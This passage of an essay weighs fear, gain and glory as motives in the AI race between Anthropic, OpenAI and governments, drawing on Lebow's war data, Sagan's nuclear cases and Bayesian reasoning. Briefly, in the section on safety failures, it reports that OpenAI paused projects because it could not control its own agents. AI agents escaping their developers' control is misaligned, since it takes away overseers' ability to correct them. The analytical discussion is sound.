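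Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants Congress to require 60–90 days of every company. He also called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is thus willing to slow down a little by itself and much more if others have to do the same. A fearful company would behave like this, but so would one that wanted to look careful while slowing down as little as possible.

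In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude after full self-improvement begins. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

The six-week delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to see the new start date. Letting evaluators confirm the delay would reassure a frightened rival, but it would also show a greedy one that it had a chance to get ahead.

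Of the three motives, glory was the worst predictor of what the companies did. Altman publicly agreed with his main competitor by name, which someone unwilling to be seen yielding would be unlikely to do. Trump did refuse to yield, though he may simply have cared about winning rather than glory.

But the companies may have found a way to take pride in slowing down. Altman said he hoped other laboratories would build on OpenAI's safety cases, and OpenAI published its November essay within hours of Anthropic's. Amodei openly tries to use this kind of rivalry, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

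In the table with the shared disaster, blame does more than praise to make developers hold back. Suppose a developer that holds back alone earns admiration worth 10, raising the value of that outcome from 2 to 12. The chance that each presses on falls only from about 8% to about 4%, because each still prefers to press on if it expects the other to hold back. But if a developer that presses on alone loses recruits, customers or respect worth even slightly more than 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does. A fine of the same size would have the same effect. Amodei's recruits provide some of that blame when they tell a company why they turned it down.

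Thezvi doubts that the race to the top is worthwhile. To lead it, Anthropic also has to compete to build the most capable models, which encourages others to build them faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also admits that his method works to some extent for companies that aren't in front, which weakens the case that Anthropic needs the lead.

### Safety failures, regulation and share sales

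OpenAI's pauses may have had little to do with its rivals. A company that can't control its own agents has a reason to stop and repair its systems even if it has no competitors. Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security effort, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The need for repairs explains the timing better than fear or gain does. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, and it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many customers were using Astra. Pausing some training is easier when a company needs the chips for customers anyway, though the incidents are the better documented cause.

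Safety failures explain less of what Anthropic did. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Anthropic had experienced similar but less serious incidents. But he said that no incident had caused the delay to pretraining. The 18,000 security problems still suggest there was plenty to repair.

The aim could also be regulation that keeps competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that complicated rules for frontier laboratories would let the companies that can afford the lawyers write them and exclude others. He has a point about who would have influence. But Amodei also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The motive fits OpenAI's November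 essay even less well, because the essay didn't call for government involvement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of the call for a slowdown because Anthropic, which made it, was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from an agreement that leaves everyone where they are, even if its concern is genuine. But if the proposal had mainly protected Anthropic's lead, OpenAI would have had a good reason to reject it. The agreement on evaluators doesn't settle the matter, because neither company gave way to the other by agreeing.

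The share sale is harder to connect with the slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it began trading on November 19. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus, filed on October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Five weeks after the filing, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

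Amodei may have hoped that a reputation for caution would attract investors in September. Anthropic had already sold the shares by the time of the November essay, so a higher price would bring it no more money from that sale, though it would still benefit employees and other shareholders. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of November 30, but funds that follow a major share index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

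## Whether motives can be told apart, and which has weighed most

Hobbes himself gave the best reason to doubt that glory is a separate motive. If "reputation of power, is power", a government that seeks admiration may only want the allies that admiration attracts, and a company that seeks fame may only want customers. Glory would then be a way of pursuing safety or gain rather than a third cause of quarrel.

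Hobbes's definitions encourage reading glory as a means of survival. As Piirimäe points out, *Leviathan* defines a man's value as the price others would give for the use of his power. On Piirimäe's account, whatever people naturally strive for, including glory, must help to keep them alive.

But Hobbes also describes glory that serves no purpose, or is "tending to no end", which he calls vain-glory. He illustrates it with revenge taken without regard to the example it sets or any future profit. Piirimäe counts reckless glory-seekers as vain in this sense, along with cowardly ones, who boast of untested power and back away from danger.

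The objection therefore holds for defensive glory, the refusal to be undervalued, but not for the reckless kind. However, people driven by either kind will fight over an insult, so a single fight doesn't show which kind motivated the person who started it.

### Standing as a means and as an end

The difference between motives matters because it affects what would make a party stop. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, and pressing on alone is worth 3 plus 2 for the standing it brings. Pressing on alone is then worth 5, so the government won't hold back even if its rival does. If it values standing only for the allies it attracts, a treaty that guarantees those allies either way removes the extra 2, and restraint becomes the better choice. If only 0.5 of the 2 comes from allies and the rest is pleasure in being ahead, pressing on alone is still worth 4.5 after the treaty, which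 is more than restraint.

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) review decades of research on this question in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*. They agree that leaders care a great deal about standing, but consider it largely futile to argue over whether leaders want it for its own sake or because it is useful, since the two motives are so intertwined. Most of the usual evidence fails to separate them. For example, a culture may teach people to value honour because honour is useful, and a war for prestige that ends in disaster may still have been a sensible risk given what leaders knew at the time.

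Even giving up money or safety for reputation is weak evidence of a desire for glory, since the reputation may bring more money or safety later. During the Cold War, the United States threatened nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Carrying out the threat might have been suicidal, but the threat would have been more believable coming from a leader too proud to back down. A seemingly irrational love of honour can therefore help keep a country safe.

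Dafoe and colleagues are right that a leader's sacrifice for standing isn't enough to show his motive, but calling the attempt to tell motives apart futile seems too strong. One can look at cases where standing is no longer useful. A leader who wants reputation as a means should care less about it when little time remains to benefit from it, care only about the opinion of people who can help or harm him, and accept the same safety or gain in another form. A leader who wants standing for its own sake would still make sacrifices for it near the end of his career, care about the opinion of posterity, and refuse the substitute. Kennedy came close to refusing one when he said that weather and communications satellites could wait.

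Some of the research in the review fits the view that reputation is a means to other ends. Dafoe reasoned that leaders should care most about their reputation early in office, when others know them less well and they have longer to benefit from it. Leaders' behaviour in conflicts fitted this. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that governments have more reason to resist one separatist group when many others might make demands later.

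Other results are harder to interpret. Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared American presidents from the South, where a culture of honour was strong, with other presidents. The evidence fitted their prediction that presidents who cared more about a reputation for resolve would use force more often, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more of them. But a Southern upbringing may have taught these men to value honour for its own sake, or only to see it as more useful.

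There is also some doubt about whether reputation really is power. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press searched historical documents and found little sign that officials judged a rival's resolve by its past conduct. Dafoe and colleagues reply that officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows, which usually includes a rival's reputation. An article in War on the Rocks gives the counterexample of Saddam Hussein, who stood firm in 2003 partly because two decades of American policy had led him to doubt that Americans would accept heavy losses. If the sceptics are right, though, leaders who fight for reputation are mistaken about what it brings them, but they may still want it only as a means.

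In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, Barry O'Neill separates power over someone from power to do something, and thinks the second is easier to tell apart from status. A country's chips and data centres give it power to do something, and outsiders can count them. Other governments' deference to that country is much closer to status.

### Why pleading fear proves little

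A party can excuse its ambition by saying it is afraid. Fear makes a better excuse than greed or pride because it puts the blame on the rival. Talk of a race can also bring money or lighter rules, as when OpenAI cited competition with China in arguing about copyright.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much such a plea is worth:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a fearful party would do this ÷ chance that an ambitious party would)

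An act can separate motives only if one motive makes it much more likely than another does. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a government is equally likely to be fearful or ambitious. If 95% of fearful governments and 80% of ambitious ones would give a speech about the danger they face, such a speech raises the chance that the government is fearful from 50% to 54%. If 60% of fearful governments but only 10% of ambitious ones would let foreign inspectors into their own AI projects, agreeing to inspections raises it from 50% to 86%. Ten speeches would have nearly the same effect if each were independent evidence, but they aren't, because the same officials write them for the same purpose.

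A frightened government may boast because admitting fear could encourage its rival. Talk of winning therefore doesn't prove that a government wants glory.

Public statements can also change a party's motives. The political scientist James Fearon argued that voters punish leaders who lose credibility or honour abroad, a penalty he called domestic audience costs. A president who, out of fear, declares that the country must win the AI race may later find it humiliating to stop, even after the fear has gone. Surveys support Fearon's claim, according to Dafoe and colleagues, but studies of real crises have found that voters care more about the policy than about whether leaders keep their word.

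### A ranking of the evidence

The best evidence of a party's motives comes from choices that show how much it will give up, and from private records, made at the time, that may show what it hoped to get. The ranking of motives below is a judgement, and a well-documented case can overturn it.

| Evidence, strongest first | Why it deserves weight | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A costly choice that fits one motive much better than the others | The party pays if it is pretending | The choice may have cost less than it seems |
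| Private records from the time | The speaker isn't addressing the public | People try to persuade each other and leave out what everyone knows |
| Statements with a legal penalty for lying, such as a share prospectus | A false claim can be expensive | Lawyers choose the wording and list every risk |
| Later testimony and memoirs | Witnesses can explain the details | Witnesses defend their own conduct |
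| Public speeches and strategies | They show what the speaker expects an audience to accept | Pleading fear costs almost nothing |

An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests. For example, Brockman and Sutskever's admission that the prospect of money had influenced them is better evidence than anything they wrote about Google's ambitions. Private records deserve less weight when one side in a dispute chose which ones to publish.

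Sacrifices pose a separate problem as evidence, because parties choose whether to make them. Dafoe and colleagues explain that leaders whose reputations would suffer greatly from backing down tend not to back down, so the cases historians can observe understate the damage. The same may be true of pauses in AI development. Suppose a pause would mean a loss of 1 for each of two companies and 9 for each of two others, and each company will pause if its loss would be below 5. Only the first two pause. Anyone who studied those pauses would put the average loss at 1, when the average across all four companies is 5.

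### Counting words

Systematically counting security, economic and prestige language in the AI strategies and company texts of 2024 to 2026 might be fairer than choosing quotations. The count would show which arguments officials and companies prefer and how those arguments change with the audience, but it would be much weaker evidence of why they act. I have not checked whether anyone has done such a count.

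Dafoe and colleagues ran into some of the difficulties when they measured what share of the articles mentioning war in four academic journals also mentioned reputation, honour or prestige. They had to leave out "status" because it turns up in unrelated phrases such as "status quo". The share that mentioned prestige had fallen in recent decades, but they couldn't say whether scholars had lost interest in the subject or had only stopped using the word. Counting uses of "leadership" in AI texts would raise a similar problem, because the word can mean a larger market share, a safer position or a higher rank.

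A more useful study would compare what an organisation says in public and in private, or before and after it needs something from a government. If a company spoke of foreign danger mainly when it was asking for subsidies or lighter rules, the timing would be evidence that its motive was gain.

### Motives for war since 1648

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow made the best-known attempt to count motives across many conflicts in his 2010 book *Why Nations Fight*, and he describes the same data in *The Past and Future of War*. He listed wars between states since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people in combat and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power, which left 94 of roughly 150 wars. He then used historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to decide who had started each war and why.

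Lebow sorted the motives for war into security, material interest, standing, revenge and other motives. Security includes any war begun to protect territory, independence or a regime. Standing means rank among states. The motives total 107 because some wars had more than one.

| Motive | Times counted | Share of the 107 motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
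| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Standing accounts for 58% of the motives and was a motive in 66% of the 94 wars. *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (Lebow, 2013) presents the same conclusion to general readers. This conclusion contradicts the many scholars who treat insecurity as the main cause of war.

He tried not to favour his own theory. Where historians seriously disagreed, he counted more than one motive, and he chose motives other than standing where he could. He thinks Germany and Austria went to war in 1914 mainly for standing, but he gave security equal weight because others read the evidence differently. He also separated motives from war aims. A king may want a province for its taxes, for its fortresses or because taking it will impress other kings, so knowing that he wanted the province doesn't establish his motive.

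The method still depends heavily on one scholar's judgement. *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of *Why Nations Fight* doubts that anyone can establish leaders' motives from secondary sources centuries after their deaths. It also questions Lebow's decision not to test for statistical significance. He defends this by saying that he included every relevant war and so had no sample to test. That is reasonable, and such tests wouldn't have shown whether he had identified the motives correctly anyway. It would have helped more if other scholars had classified the same wars without knowing his answers. The article is also careless with some totals, saying in one passage that rising powers started 29 wars and in another that they started 16.

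Security would become the most common motive only if Lebow had mistaken fear for a wish for standing in at least 22 of the 62 cases. More seriously, he counted only the motives of those who started wars. He concedes that this understates security, which matters much more to the states they attack. If we add one defender for each war and assume that all 94 fought for security, it accounts for 56% of the motives and standing for 31%. Standing may therefore explain why many wars began, even though fear explains why much of the fighting continued.

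### Three explanations of the bomb

A nuclear weapons programme resembles an AI race more closely than a war does, because governments pay scientists to build something before a rival can. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares three explanations. States may build the bomb to counter a foreign threat, to serve the interests of groups at home, or to symbolise that they are modern and important. A state can also win respect by giving up the bomb, so the desire for status doesn't always lead states to build it.

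Most officials and scholars preferred the first explanation, that states build the bomb in response to threats. It gives a neat sequence in which the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to American threats and later Soviet hostility, India to China, and Pakistan to India. Sagan objects that the evidence comes largely from decision-makers who have an interest in saying that they served their country. Scholars also tend to start from a decision to build the bomb and look back for a threat that must have caused it.

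India is his main counterexample. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war. If fear had driven the Indian government, it should have begun an emergency programme or sought protection from a nuclear power. India did neither consistently. Its officials argued for years, and the head of its atomic agency, Homi Bhabha, campaigned for a bomb using cost estimates that left out the reactors. His successor opposed nuclear explosives and stopped the preparations. India didn't test a device until May 1974.

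Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made that decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of it about ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how the weapon would affect their war plans. The economy was in recession, and her popularity had fallen to its lowest point. In the month after the test, public support for her rose by a third, and 90% of the people who had heard of the explosion told pollsters they were proud of it.

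Sagan admits that this doesn't prove she wanted votes. She asked no questions at the crucial meetings and never explained her decision, so even the scientists who pressed for the test couldn't say why she approved it. But if defence had been the main purpose, it would be strange to leave out the military. The public's pride also shows how glory and gain can work together, since a politician can benefit from her voters' wish for standing without sharing it.

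Sagan concludes that each explanation, including fear, fits some countries well and others badly. South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, said the country built six bombs because of a Soviet threat and gave them up when the threat ended. The timing fits, but de Klerk, too, was explaining his country's choices in public. Farago (2025) thinks Sagan's article made it much harder to choose one explanation, which is inconvenient for governments because the remedies for different motives conflict. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons may calm the ally's fear, but it also suggests that important countries rely on such weapons.

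### What carries over to AI

Sagan's account of weapons laboratories is probably the part of his argument most useful for understanding AI. He draws on studies of the Cold War that describe how weapons scientists favoured new designs because the work was exciting and brought their laboratories money and prestige. The scientists found sponsors in the armed forces and encouraged extreme views of foreign threats. A state could therefore act as if it were afraid when much of the pressure came from people who wanted funding or recognition. AI companies have similar incentives when they advise governments about China, though their warnings may still be correct.

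India's ten-year delay also suggests a way to test whether a government fears a rival's superintelligence. A government that does should hurry to build its own or seek guarantees from the rival. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing to AGI, fear of an American superintelligence probably isn't yet a strong motive in Beijing. Chinese officials may not expect such a system soon, or they may be hiding their response.

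Lebow's percentages don't transfer to the rivalry over AI, even if standing started most of the wars he studied. A war has a beginning and usually an identifiable attacker, but nobody can name the day an AI race began, and most of the parties can claim to be responding to someone else. Neither Lebow nor Sagan studied companies that have to fund their work by selling it, so the percentages are little help in explaining why Amazon builds data centres.

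For governments, Lebow's result is at least a reason not to accept security as the explanation just because officials offer it. He expects wars among the leading powers to become rarer, partly because winning them no longer brings much standing. States could still seek standing in other ways, and he notes that they have already spent vast sums on space exploration and national airlines with little hope of profit. AI could become another way to compete for standing.

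Beliefs about wealth may also matter. Six of the wars that Lebow attributes to material interest took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when rulers thought the world's wealth was fixed and one country could grow rich only at another's expense. Such wars became rarer once leaders saw trade as good for both sides. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will take everything holds something like the older view, and it could fight for gain even if AI would make both it and its rivals richer.
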